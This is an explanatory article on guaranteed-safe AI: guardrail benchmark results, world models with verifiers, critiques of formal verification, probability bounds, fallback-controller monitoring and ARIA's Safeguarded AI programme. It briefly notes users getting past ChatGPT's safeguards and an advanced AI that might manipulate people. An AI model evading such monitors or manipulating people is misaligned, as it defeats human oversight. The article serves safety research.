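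The main results come from one attempt per task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of tasks on average and AgentSpec on 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. AgentSpec still broke rules in about 9% of tasks. In the main airline test with this model, Soteria cost about four times as much as no guardrail because it made a new plan after every customer message. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, it cost less.

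### Guarantees about the wider world

Soteria can work with a simple model of the world, because an airline's booking tools do only a few things and people designed them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar arrangement for powerful AI systems whose actions affect the physical world and society. It has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
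- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The AI system itself can remain a black box, as a language model does when VAL checks its plans. The researchers argue against relying on tests because tests only partly resemble real use, and an adversary may find an input the testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

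They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited rank higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank above those. One system can combine different kinds, such as a precise model of its own sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

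The main objection is that nobody can build a good enough model of the things that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. For example, engineers formally verified software for the Mars rover Perseverance, but this didn't prove that the rover would land. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions failed, and software accounted for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would then have cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

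Biology is much harder to simulate. Dickson argues that a computer would have to simulate a new virus in a human body for years to predict whether it would harm people. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, all more complicated. The simulation would also need accurate data about its starting state. Researchers at Google took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

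Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that verification with a world model still requires someone to show that the model matches the real world well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong and why.

### Models that admit what they don't know

One answer is that a model can be reliable without being precise. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Researchers in formal methods call a model a sound overapproximation if it includes everything that can really happen, and perhaps some things that can't. A proof that holds for every case in such a model also holds in the real world.

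Allowing for more possibilities in a planning model helps rule out plans that could fail, but it also leaves fewer plans that can be proved safe. Suppose the model allows the truck's tank to hold anything from 0 to 50 litres. A plan that sets off without refuelling can no longer be proved to deliver the parcel, which is correct because the tank may be empty. A plan that fills the tank first can be proved to work, provided there is a pump at A. But if the model also allows the pump to be broken and any road to be closed, no plan can be proved to work.

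Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people this way too. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing a range of possible behaviours for each person and proving the system safe for all of them. That can work for a pedestrian, who can't run at 100 kilometres an hour. A critic who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could do the same for human psychology, given that an advanced AI might manipulate people. This is a serious difficulty, because a model that allows any reaction to a message can't be used to distinguish safe messages from dangerous ones.

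Another answer is to prove a bound on the probability of harm. Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, points out that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the plan is safe for n steps according to the model, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

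(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1%, this is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 steps and only 37% for 1,000. To keep it at 99% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 0.001%. The value of ε can't be proved. It has to be estimated from observations, which raise the same doubts as any other test, such as whether future road conditions will resemble past ones.

Guarantees over short periods are easier to get, and a monitor can renew them. In one design that Ammann describes, an advanced controller does the work while a simple, cautious one stands by. Before each step, the verifier only has to prove that the cautious controller could still take over and keep the system safe, not that the advanced controller will be safe forever. For the truck, this might mean checking before each leg that it has enough fuel to reach either the destination or a petrol station. If observations don't match the model, the cautious controller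 takes over at once. This design needs a safe fallback, which is easy to find for a truck because it can pull over, but much harder to find once a million people have read a message.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers to rely on tests alone. They add that if an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the system's own model might be impossible for people to read or audit.

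The two sides disagree less about narrow problems. A comment on Dickson's essay points out that the proposals include DNA-synthesis machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This requires checking each order against a list, without simulating a human body. The proof would cover the pathogens on the list but wouldn't show whether a new sequence is dangerous.

### Work since 2024

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann leads it now. Its original aim was to demonstrate AI running physical systems under mathematical guarantees, in the hope that governments and companies would agree to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

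The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to pay a team to train specialised ones. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18 million moved to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. It turned first to cybersecurity, where Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems.

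ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress and doesn't suggest that modelling the physical world proved impossible. Still, the first demonstrations will now be in software, where models are comparatively easy to get right because people designed it and can read its code. Some work on physical systems continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

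Other researchers want AI systems to learn their world models from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a formal, simplified model as they go and measure how much it differs from what they observe. That measurement could provide a value for ε, at least for situations like those the agents have already encountered.

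The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) emphasises that a learned model can make accurate predictions and still lead to unsafe decisions. Planning can make the problem worse. Suppose a learned map is right about 999 roads out of 1,000, and its one mistake is a shortcut from A to C that doesn't exist. A test on randomly chosen roads would put the map's accuracy at about 99.9%. But a planner looks for the shortest route, so it will send every parcel from A to C by the nonexistent shortcut.
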